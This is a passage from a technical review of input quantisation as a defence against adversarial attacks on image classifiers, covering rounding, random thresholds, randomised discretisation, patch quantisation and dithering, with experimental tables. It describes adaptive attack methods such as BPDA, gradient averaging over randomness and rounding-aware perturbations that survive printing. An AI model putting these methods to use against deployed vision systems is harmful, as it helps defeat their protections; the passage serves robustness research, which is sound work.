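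Quantisation probably fails on photographs because the network's gradient varies with the input. Rounding to two levels changes evenly spread pixel values by an average of about 64/255, roughly twenty times the attacker's budget. The network therefore receives an image far from the one at which the attacker computed the gradient, and the gradient's components there may have different sizes and signs. This cannot happen in a linear model, because its gradient is the same for every input.

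An attack that depends less on the exact starting picture should then lose less of its effect. Belousov and colleagues also ran the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which makes several copies of the picture, resizes, flips or rotates parts of them at random, and averages the gradients. With three-level rounding, which neither attack took into account, SIA reduced accuracy to 65.66%, compared with 80.08% for PGD.

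The same nonlinearity probably explains part of why distortion rose from 0.214 to 0.945 when He and colleagues attacked three-bit rounding on CIFAR-10. The linear calculation predicts no increase for an attacker who ignores the thresholds, and a fall to about 0.02 for one who moves only the values that will cross them.

The gap is partly because the search used by He and colleagues did not aim at thresholds, so it could not find perturbations as small as the calculation allows. It also followed gradients computed on unrounded pictures. These may have been a poor guide, because rounding evenly spread values to three bits moves a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 2.3, more than ten times the perturbation that fooled the undefended network. The experiment does not show how much of the increase came from real protection and how much from a weak search. The distortion also varied a great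 deal between pictures. One printed example has a distortion of only 0.0194, though rounding alone may have brought that picture close to being misclassified.

On MNIST, three-bit rounding raised the distortion only from 1.38 to 1.43, even though most pixels there already sit on a quantisation level. Attacks on MNIST make much larger changes. A distortion of 1.38 spread evenly over 100 pixels would change each by 0.138, almost a full step, and rounding does not erase changes that large.

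### Adaptive tests beyond handwritten digits

An attacker can handle the changing gradient by computing it at the rounded picture, as BPDA does. Chen and colleagues ran BPDA against quantisation with evenly spaced levels on four datasets besides MNIST. The four include Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes instead of digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Chen and colleagues removed the benchmark's darkest pictures, which are especially easy to attack.

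Results on Fashion-MNIST were between those on the digits and those on the photographs. At a budget of 0.1, two-level rounding raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 38.07% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. In an adversarially trained network, rounding lowered robust accuracy from 71.53% to 66.52% and clean accuracy from 86.26% to 82.68%.

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for colour pictures when they put the quantiser in front of an already trained network. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

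| Pictures and network | Budget | No rounding | 8 levels | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 95.01 / 4.20 | 83.66 / 9.12 | 38.30 / 18.05 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 87.25 / 45.50 | 86.51 / 46.80 | 74.59 / 34.30 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 8/255 | 97.35 / 7.83 | 95.06 / 18.28 | 61.91 / 32.12 |
| Traffic signs, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 94.11 / 74.34 | 93.08 / 74.46 | 68.43 / 55.55 |
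| ImageNet, ordinary | 1/255 | 94.50 / 27.50 | 88.10 / 30.80 | 50.80 / 24.40 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 96.40 / 5.20 | 94.00 / 12.90 | 56.20 / 11.90 |

Quantising to eight levels raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by about five points and lowered its clean accuracy by eleven. In the adversarially trained network, it raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points. A gain that small could come from the quantiser making the attack slightly less efficient, without making the network more robust. The best result among the ordinary networks was on traffic signs at eight levels, where robust accuracy rose by ten points and clean accuracy fell by two, but the attack still succeeded on most pictures.

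The ImageNet figures deserve less weight because the attack on the ordinary network was far from the strongest possible. It took a single step at a budget of 1/255, and the network kept 27.50% accuracy even with no defence. Stronger attacks would probably lower every figure in that row.

Retraining a network on rounded pictures helps it cope with the lost detail. On CIFAR-10 with two levels, retraining raised the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 38.30% to 80.38% and its robust accuracy from 18.05% to 46.44%. The undefended network's robust accuracy was 4.20%, and the linear calculation doesn't predict such a large improvement. At a budget of 2/255, only about 48 of 3,072 evenly spread values lie close enough to the single threshold to cross it. An attacker can flip about as many pixels in a typical MNIST digit, and a network trained on black-and-white channels may learn to ignore a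 few dozen wrong values.

However, clean accuracy fell by nearly fifteen points, from 95.01% to 80.38%. The adversarially trained network without a quantiser had almost the same robust accuracy, 45.50%, against a perturbation budget four times as large, and it classified 87.25% of clean pictures correctly. Retraining also failed to help on traffic signs with two quantisation levels, where robust accuracy fell from 32.12% to 29.60%.

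The loss of detail affects other tasks even more than classification. Belousov and colleagues also used DINOv2 to mark out the objects in pictures (segmentation) and to find matching photographs of the same building (retrieval). Before any attack, the standard segmentation score fell from 79.26% to 64.08% with three levels and to 43.95% with two. The retrieval score fell from 84.46% to 77.65% with three levels and to 42.92% with two. Nobody had retrained the model for rounded pictures, but a defender who uses a quantiser to avoid retraining has to accept these losses.

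### Few distant levels or many close ones

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on which colours are common, so a better choice of levels might protect more with fewer drawbacks. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the levels to the training pictures. Both choose a list of whole colours, called a codebook, and replace each pixel with the nearest colour on the list. One is the method from their idealised model, which looks for the most common colours. The other, k-medoids, picks colours from the pictures to reduce the total distance between pixels and their nearest codebook colours as far as it can.

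Fitting the levels helped on Fashion-MNIST. Chen and colleagues retrained an adversarially trained network on images rounded to two levels chosen by k-medoids. It reached 74.32% robust accuracy, nearly three points more than without rounding, and its clean accuracy also rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, fitting made little difference. The table gives the ordinary network's clean accuracy, followed by its robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, with codebooks from the first method.

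| Colours | Finished network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.20 / 15.90 | 68.50 / 46.70 |
| 10 | 42.70 / 16.40 | 81.60 / 43.40 |
| 50 | 67.70 / 12.50 | 89.70 / 37.10 |
| 100 | 86.30 / 7.60 | 92.80 / 23.90 |
| 300 | 91.30 / 7.60 | 94.40 / 20.50 |
| All | 95.01 / 4.20 | – |

The retrained network scored 80.38% and 46.44% with eight colours, produced by two evenly spaced levels in each of three channels. Ten fitted colours gave about the same result, so fitting didn't help there. With 300 colours from k-medoids, the finished network had 8.56% robust accuracy. Adversarially trained networks again gained about a point on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On ImageNet, 300 colours from the first method raised the ordinary network's accuracy under the same weak attack from 27.50% to 34.80%, but lowered its clean accuracy by five points.

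In the retrained column, every gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues explain this with a one-pixel image whose range of values, from 0 to 1, is divided into ten equal intervals that alternate between two classes. With two evenly spaced levels, each level covers five intervals, three of one class and two of the other, so no classifier can get more than 60% right. With ten levels, one in the middle of each interval, a classifier can get everything right, but no value is more than 0.05 from the edge of its interval, and crossing that edge changes the class. To avoid merging pictures from different classes, a defender therefore has to put the thresholds within the attacker's reach.

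The argument assumes that the regions belonging to different classes are small and interleaved, as they seem to be in an ordinary network, where a tiny change is often enough to reach a wrong label. Adversarial training makes these regions coarser. This fits the results for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 24.40% with two colours to 46.90% with 300. Such a network can already handle small changes, so it benefits more from extra detail than from wider spacing between levels.

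The number of rounded pictures an attacker can produce is also far larger for a photograph than for a typical MNIST digit, where it is 2⁴⁷. For the median CIFAR-10 picture with a codebook of 300 colours, Chen and colleagues put the number at about 300²⁷⁶, which has more than 680 digits. This is equivalent to a choice of between four and five colours for each of the 1,024 pixels. Checking every combination to obtain a certificate is therefore infeasible.

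The quantiser contributes little when so many pictures remain reachable, because the network has to give the right answer on nearly all of them by itself. The large number does not prove that one of those pictures fools the network. For the adversarially trained network, the number is similar, yet it still withstood BPDA on nearly half the test pictures.

Adversarial training on rounded pictures did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures rounded to 50 colours. Its robust accuracy reached almost 100% on the training pictures but never exceeded 50% on new ones. Their explanation is that training corrects the network's labels for the rounded pictures an attacker can reach from the training set, but a new photograph gives the attacker different rounded pictures to choose from.

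### Rounding inside the network

Many networks that run on phones and other small devices also round their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) found that this made a network more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. If rounding removed perturbations, rounding at every layer should have made the network less vulnerable. Lin, Gan and Han rounded the activations of a CIFAR-10 network to different precisions and attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255.

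| Precision of activations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% |

Five-bit rounding barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures, but reduced it by nine points under attack. Hidden gradients cannot explain this loss, since they would make the rounded network look more robust. Lin and colleagues also used the straight-through estimator, which lets gradients pass through the rounding step.

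An experiment to find the cause measured the distance between each of 128 test pictures and its attacked version after the first layer, with and without three-bit rounding. Rounding reduced this distance for perturbation budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones.

The linear calculation shows how rounding can increase this distance while leaving the average shift unchanged. If a fraction ε/Δ of the values moves by the step Δ, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation grows by a factor of √(Δ/ε). For a CIFAR-10 image with eight levels and the standard budget, it grows from about 1.7 to 3.7. If the values were evenly spread, the perturbation would grow for every ε below Δ. In the experiment, small perturbations shrank, which suggests that many of the first layer's activations were not close to a threshold.

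Later layers make the problem worse, because each can enlarge the difference it receives. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can do this, and the product of all the layers' constants limits the growth across the whole network. If each of 28 layers had a constant of 1.2, a perturbation could grow up to 165 times. A perturbation that is too small to cross many thresholds at first can therefore cross many in later layers. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification and found it more severe with fewer bits.

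The remedy was to train the layers to enlarge differences as little as possible. With the strongest version of this training, accuracy under FGSM reached 51.8% at five bits, compared with 49.1% at full precision. Rounding now helped a little, but most of the improvement over the original 39.3% came from the training. FGSM is a weak attack, so these figures probably overstate the robustness of all the networks.

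*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports a similar crossover. Networks with two-bit or four-bit precision kept more accuracy than full-precision ones under small perturbations but lost it faster as the attack grew stronger. The paper attributes part of the early advantage to distorted gradients, so some of it may disappear under a better attack. Adversarial training does not remove the problem either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) finds that errors from rounding the weights harm adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones.

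## Is a change smaller than the quantisation step always noise?

A digital receiver can safely discard small deviations because the sender put no information in them. There is no such guarantee for a photograph, where small differences in brightness can come from the scene, the camera's noise or an attacker. A quantiser treats them all alike. Some changes smaller than a typical step help predict the right label, and others can turn one handwritten digit into another.

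### The precision argument

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the main reason for ignoring tiny changes. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a rational classifier should give the same answer with and without a perturbation if every part of it is smaller than that. They limit the argument to problems whose classes are well separated. They allow much larger changes on the nearly binary MNIST digits, which people can still read easily after every pixel changes by 0.25.

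The argument works for a single value, but tiny changes to many values add up, as they did in the linear cat-and-dog model. On an ImageNet photograph, a change of 1/255 to every value can shift a linear score by about 590 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding one message inside another). The model responds to whatever signal matches its weights, even if other signals in the picture are far stronger.

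A sum of tiny changes can also carry real information. Suppose a cloud thins and a varied scene brightens by half a grey level, where a grey level is 1/255. No single pixel can record half a level, but the average over thousands of pixels still rises by about that much because of the dither effect.

### Attacks saved as 8-bit images

Saving a picture in an 8-bit file is a form of input quantisation with 256 levels. The original picture already consists of whole grey levels, so rounding is guaranteed to remove any change smaller than half a level. Photographs rarely meet this condition under other forms of input quantisation.

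Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, analysed how rounding pixel values to whole levels affects attacks. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so rounding removes a change of 0.4 of a level but enlarges one of 0.6 to a full level. Rounding also tends to shrink a randomly directed perturbation if its root-mean-square size is below about 0.28 of a level. Researchers had mostly overlooked the problem. Of 25 papers on attacks at two vision conferences in 2019, 88% presented attacks that produced images with fractional values, which ordinary image files cannot store. A defender could have blocked most of those attacks by checking that every value was a whole number.

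An attacker can avoid the loss by choosing which way to round each value. If the attack wants to change a value by u, and rounding adds an error q, Bonnet and colleagues choose between the whole numbers above and below by minimising

(u + q)² + λgq

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, g is the gradient of the true label's probability minus the wrong label's, so a negative product gq helps the attack. A search finds the smallest λ that still fools the network, using at most 18 runs of the network per picture.

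With plain rounding, the strongest attacks failed on most pictures, but with this method they worked almost as well as before. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled a street sign as a doormat after a change with a root-mean-square size of 0.32 of a level. Since each value can change only by a whole number of levels, at most about a tenth of the values in that picture can have changed. Fooling an adversarially trained version of the network took a change of 6.91 levels, more than twenty times as large. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had already used a simpler repair, which rounds the picture and then adjusts one pixel at a time if the attack has stopped working.

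So 8-bit storage does discard changes as the precision argument requires, but only changes too small to matter much to an attacker. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) restricted their attacks to whole grey levels from the start, and FGSM with a budget of only 2/255 still halved the accuracy of an ImageNet network.

They then printed attacked pictures on an office printer and photographed the prints with a phone. The table shows the network's accuracy for three attacks, each on 102 randomly chosen pictures. The "least likely" attack takes many small steps towards the label that the network gives the lowest probability.

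| Attack and budget | Attacked files | Photographs of attacked prints | Photographs of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Iterated FGSM, 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, 2/255 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Least likely, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least likely, 2/255 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

Cruder attacks survived better. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photography destroy the finer details on which the iterated attacks depend. None of these attacks accounted for the printer or camera, but *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with attacks that did. These attacks computed the loss from the network's output on the photographed print and used the straight-through substitution to pass the gradient back. In these tests, ordinary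 FGSM and PGD perturbations did not survive printing, but the adapted ones often cut accuracy to zero with perturbation limits between 2/255 and 16/255.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

The linear sum does not explain why training produces a network that responds to tiny changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that networks respond to faint patterns because those patterns help them classify inputs correctly.

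They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of

y · f(x)

is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made y · f(x + δ) as small as possible on every picture. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

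To test whether useful but non-robust features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new label for each training picture, and use PGD to push the network towards that label with a small perturbation.
3. Store the attacked picture with its new label. To a person it looks like a mistake, for instance a clear picture of a dog with the label "frog".
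4. Train a second network on these pictures alone, and test it on clean pictures with their correct labels.

The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, which changes each value by about 2.3/255 if spread evenly. When the new labels were random, the second network classified 63.3% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original pictures.

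In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every class the label of the next class, so all dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would label a new dog "frog" and get nearly every clean picture wrong. The second network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, it gave the next class's label only 16.2% of the time. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the second network got only 5.8% of clean pictures right and gave 65.5% the next class's label.

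They also built a training set with most of the faint patterns removed. To replace each original picture, they altered an unrelated one until it produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.4% clean accuracy, ten points lower than training on the originals, but raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2% when perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.25.

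### How much of an attack is a useful pattern?

One objection is that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. The stricter version answers this objection because its visible features point to the wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed it partly for this reason.

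In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some perturbations contain no useful pattern. His attack pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. With a budget of 8/255, it fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the strict relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the second network classified only 2.5% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

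Nakkiran also gives an example in which small changes are noise. The pictures are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, noise of up to 0.1, and wrong labels on 10% of the training pictures. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. A threshold at 0 would remove any change smaller than 0.9 and make all the pictures in each class identical. Thresholding works perfectly here because the pixel values, like those of a digital signal, stay close to two widely separated levels.

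Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of perturbation exist, but claim that removing a network's quirks will not make it robust as long as it also relies on faint, useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the same distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for attacks that do not rely directly on useful patterns.

Nobody has fully established what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset.

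Coarse quantisation can remove useful information along with the attack. A pattern of 2.3/255 is about a seventh of a four-bit step. It is also smaller than the standard CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8/255, so a quantiser coarse enough to erase the attacker's changes will usually also erase the pattern from any pixel that starts on a quantisation level. This may partly explain why eight-level rounding lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more for an ordinary network than for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network probably relied more on faint patterns, although it may also have been less accurate on unfamiliar-looking images.

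### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also be too insensitive to relevant changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. The same networks also react too strongly to irrelevant changes.

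Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether defences make this second fault worse. Their attack changes an image's true label without changing the model's answer, the reverse of the usual aim. For each MNIST digit, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

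Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label. With a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. The standard MNIST budget is therefore large enough to change which digit people see in some images.

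The next table covers only the pictures that people now read as a different digit, and shows how often each classifier gave that digit.

| Classifier | Changes of up to 0.3 | Changes of up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with one-bit input | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

These percentages come from a few dozen pictures, and even the ordinary network did badly. But every defended model did worse, including the one-bit version of ABS, which had done well under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. A one-bit quantiser makes this failure almost unavoidable. If an attacker draws a new stroke by raising black pixels to 0.3, a person sees a grey line, but the quantiser turns those pixels back to black, so the classifier receives the original digit and gives the same answer as before.

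A certificate does not help, because it proves only that the model's answer stays the same, even on pictures where it ought to change. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certificate for 87% of MNIST test pictures at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but gave the label people chose only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it gave the label people chose 12% of the time.

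Such a model can still score well on ordinary tests by using features that are robust but only incidental to the digit's identity. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it remains useful when pixel values change by 0.4. One-bit rounding preserves that number exactly. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the models agree with people more often, but models trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended one.

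### Choosing a step size

These results put limits on the step from both sides. Let ε* be the smallest change that gives a picture a different true label. If the picture's values lie on the quantiser's levels, rounding erases every change smaller than half a step, so the defender needs

ε < Δ/2 ≤ ε*

The first condition removes the attack, and the second keeps changes that matter. About a quarter of the hand-edited digits have an ε* of 0.3 or less, so no step can satisfy both conditions on them at the standard budget of 0.3.

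CIFAR-10 appears to leave more room. To erase changes of up to 8/255, a quantiser can have at most 16 evenly spaced levels, because with 17 the half-step falls just below 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and a quantiser with six levels or fewer could erase those too. Using 7 to 16 levels would therefore erase the smaller changes but keep the larger ones, though only for values that already lie on a level, and most values in a photograph do not. Rounding to so few levels would also blur the faint patterns that an ordinary network relies on.

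The size of a change is a poor guide to its meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a picture of a goldfinch, one that replaces the bird with a pineapple and one that adds random noise nobody can see, and both have the same ℓ2 size. A better measure would have to rank every picture with the same true label as closer than every picture with a different one. They prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

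## Can newer forms of quantisation repair the defence?

Newer quantisers have done well against the attacks their designers tried, but some of the best results are probably due in large part to weak attacks. Several add random noise before rounding. Others round whole patches of an image at once, or pass each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. These changes make the output harder to predict, but like plain rounding, they can also hide the gradient from an attack.

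### Random thresholds

An attacker who knows that the threshold is 0.5 can push a pixel just past it. If the defender chooses the threshold at random, the same pixel may end up on either side. Xu and colleagues drew the one-bit threshold in their MNIST detector from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0625. With no limit on the size of the changes, this reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 68% of pictures to 17%.

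Xu and colleagues then optimised the attack against thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, which raised its success rate to 46.5%. A pixel the attacker raises above 0.6 turns white at any threshold below 0.6, and about 89% of the random thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The attack had to change pixels more, so the mean ℓ2 size of successful perturbations rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and many of the pictures looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When the attacker had to produce the label the classifier considered least likely, the new attack succeeded on 28.5% of pictures, slightly more than the 24% for the original attack on a fixed threshold.

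Random thresholds also lower clean accuracy on colour pictures. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that random five-bit rounding on CIFAR-10 gave an average accuracy of 49.19% under the standard attacks from the feature-squeezing tests, compared with the 20.55% that Xu and colleagues measured for plain five-bit rounding. But clean accuracy was 85.03%, down from 94.55% with plain rounding. On MNIST the randomness made almost no difference.

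### Averaging over the randomness

The general way to attack a random defence is expectation over transformation. If r stands for the defence's random choices, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

average over r of L(Qᵣ(x + δ), y)

where L is the classifier's loss on the quantised picture. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker therefore runs the defence many times with fresh random choices, computes a gradient for each run with BPDA, and follows the mean. With 100 runs, the random part of the gradient shrinks to about a tenth, while the part common to all the runs stays the same. The attack takes 100 times as much computation, which is rarely prohibitive.

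*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random noise inside the network. Two attacks that estimate gradients from the model's output scores left it with about 79% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 86.1% on clean images. An iterated attack with full access to the model and averaged gradients reduced accuracy to 23.5%, while an adversarially trained network kept 48.3%. Randomness can therefore be a serious obstacle for an attacker who can only query a model, but much less of one for an attacker who has a copy.

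### Randomised discretisation

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, combined noise with a quantiser and proved a limit on how much any attacker can change the result. Their defence first picks a few colours from the picture, with some noise added, to serve as levels. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, replaces each noisy pixel with the nearest level, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

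Suppose the levels are 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.15, and an attacker raises a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55. A plain quantiser would turn the pixel from black to white. With the noise, the pixel comes out white 37% of the time before the attack and 63% after, so the attack makes white more likely but does not guarantee it.

The proof measures how far an attack can change the odds for the whole picture. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For distributions P and P′, it is the average of log(P/P′) over outcomes drawn from P. Let D be the divergence between the quantised clean picture and the quantised attacked picture, both of which are random. Let M be the classifier's margin on the clean picture, meaning the probability of the right label minus that of the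 likeliest wrong one. Zhang and Liang show that an attack can lower the margin by at most √(2D), so the right label remains the most likely one if

D < M²/2

The defender can then find that label by running the classifier many times and taking the most common answer. Since M is at most 1, there is no guarantee unless D is below 0.5.

Noise alone rarely brings D that low. A change of ε to one value contributes ε²/(2σ²), and the contributions of all n values add up:

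D ≤ nε²/(2σ²)

For an MNIST digit with a budget of 0.1 and σ = 0.15, this is about 174.

The quantiser helps because no processing step can make two distributions easier to tell apart, and rounding often makes them much harder to tell apart. Take a black pixel that the attacker raises from 0 to 0.1. The noise turns it white 0.04% of the time before the attack and 0.4% of the time after, so its contribution to D falls from 0.22 to 0.0025. For the pixel that moves from 0.45 to 0.55, the contribution falls only to 0.14. The quantiser is therefore most useful when pixels are close to a level, as in the guarantee for plain rounding.

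If all 784 pixels were black or white and the levels were fixed at 0 and 1, D would be at most about 1.9. This is still too high, so Zhang and Liang also tested a version that shrinks the picture first. At a budget of 0.1 it keeps 49 values, which would reduce D to about 0.12 and give a guarantee for any picture with a margin above 0.49. Choosing the levels from the picture adds a further term, because the attacker can shift them too. With shrinking, the accuracy they could certify on MNIST was consistently higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, but that was easy to beat, at only 12.0% for a budget of 0.1.

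On ImageNet the guarantee is too small to be useful. The quantiser reduced the bound on D to about a third of its value for noise alone, but the sum runs over hundreds of thousands of values. Zhang and Liang could certify pictures only for budgets below 0.1/255, less than a tenth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed around the same time, gives a stronger guarantee without a quantiser. It also adds Gaussian noise and takes the most common answer, but its proof uses the label probabilities directly. If the right label comes up 99% of the time, no perturbation of ℓ2 size below 2.33σ can change the answer. This covers an ℓ∞ budget ε of up to 2.33σ/√n, compared with 0.98σ/√n for noise alone in the KL argument. The better proof extends the budget by a factor of about 2.4, while using a quantiser to cut D to a third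 extends it by about 1.7. Both guarantees still shrink as pictures get larger.

### What the noise and the quantiser each contribute

Zhang and Liang also attacked their defence on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ordinary networks usually classify correctly. They replaced the quantiser with a smooth version, averaged the gradients over 100 random draws, and ran ten steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy under attack.

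| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Two-bit rounding | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise alone | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise and quantiser | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At the smallest budget, noise accounted for the whole improvement. At 4/255, the quantiser added another 18 points, although rounding without noise was almost useless. Levels chosen from each picture also worked better than fixed ones. In the smooth version of the defence, using eight fixed colours reduced accuracy at 4/255 from 30.5% to 15.9%.

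The attack correctly averages over the noise, but it runs for only ten steps. Even the undefended network kept 16.0% accuracy at 1/255, so a longer attack would probably lower the other figures too.

Later tests of randomised discretisation were less favourable. Dong and colleagues tested the smooth version in their ImageNet benchmark, using averaged gradients. Under attacks with full access to the model, an adversarially trained network was the most robust of the eight models they compared. They also measured a much larger loss of clean accuracy. The defended model classified 52.4% of randomly chosen ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary network.

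Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, tested the original version on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 19.77% with ten colours and 2.16% with 25. But they used noise of only 4/255, whereas Zhang and Liang had used 32/255 on ImageNet, so the weaker noise may explain part of the difference.

### Rounding whole patches

Dong and Mao's own defence quantises small square patches instead of single pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so real patches fill only a small part of the space of possible patches. Dong and Mao argue that a small perturbation should therefore move the levels less when each level is a patch.

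The better of the two versions slides a window over the picture one pixel at a time and collects every patch it passes. It adds noise to the patches, groups them into k clusters, and uses the cluster centres as quantisation levels. It then adds fresh noise to each patch and replaces it with the nearest centre. Because the patches overlap, every pixel gets several values, and the defence takes a weighted average of them.

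With 25 centres of 4 × 4 pixels, this patch quantiser had 77.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.04% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison had 58.65% under the same attack. At 16/255 the patch quantiser had 62.04%, while the best of the adversarially trained networks had 32.19%.

If these figures are right, patch quantisation gives more protection than adversarial training without any retraining. But Dong and Mao do not explain how PGD obtained a gradient through the clustering and the choice of the nearest centre, or whether it averaged over the noise. Quantisation and noise can both hide the gradient, and doubling the budget lowered accuracy by a suspiciously small six points. A convincing test would replace each choice of centre with a weighted mix of centres, as Zhang and Liang did for colours, and average over many draws of the noise.

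Dong and Mao also say that their method has higher certified accuracy than randomised discretisation at large budgets, but their evidence does not amount to a certificate. They estimated the main part of D for particular attacked pictures by sampling the cluster centres and fitting a statistical model to them. Other perturbations within the budget might give a larger D. The estimates also varied greatly with one of the model's settings.

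### Spreading the rounding error

Plain rounding to two or three levels ruins many photographs, because smooth shading turns into flat blocks. Newspapers long ago learned to print greys with black ink by varying how densely the dots are packed. Error diffusion does this on a computer. The best-known method, Floyd–Steinberg dithering, works through the picture from left to right and top to bottom. It rounds each pixel and passes the rounding error to neighbours it has not yet reached: 7/16 to the right, 3/16 below and to the left, 5/16 directly below, and 1/16 below and to the right.

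Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.34 and 0.40. Plain two-level rounding turns both black. With error diffusion, the first becomes black and passes 7/16 of 0.34, or about 0.15, to the second. This raises the second pixel to 0.55, so it becomes white. The pair now averages 0.5, which is much closer to the original average of 0.37 than solid black is.

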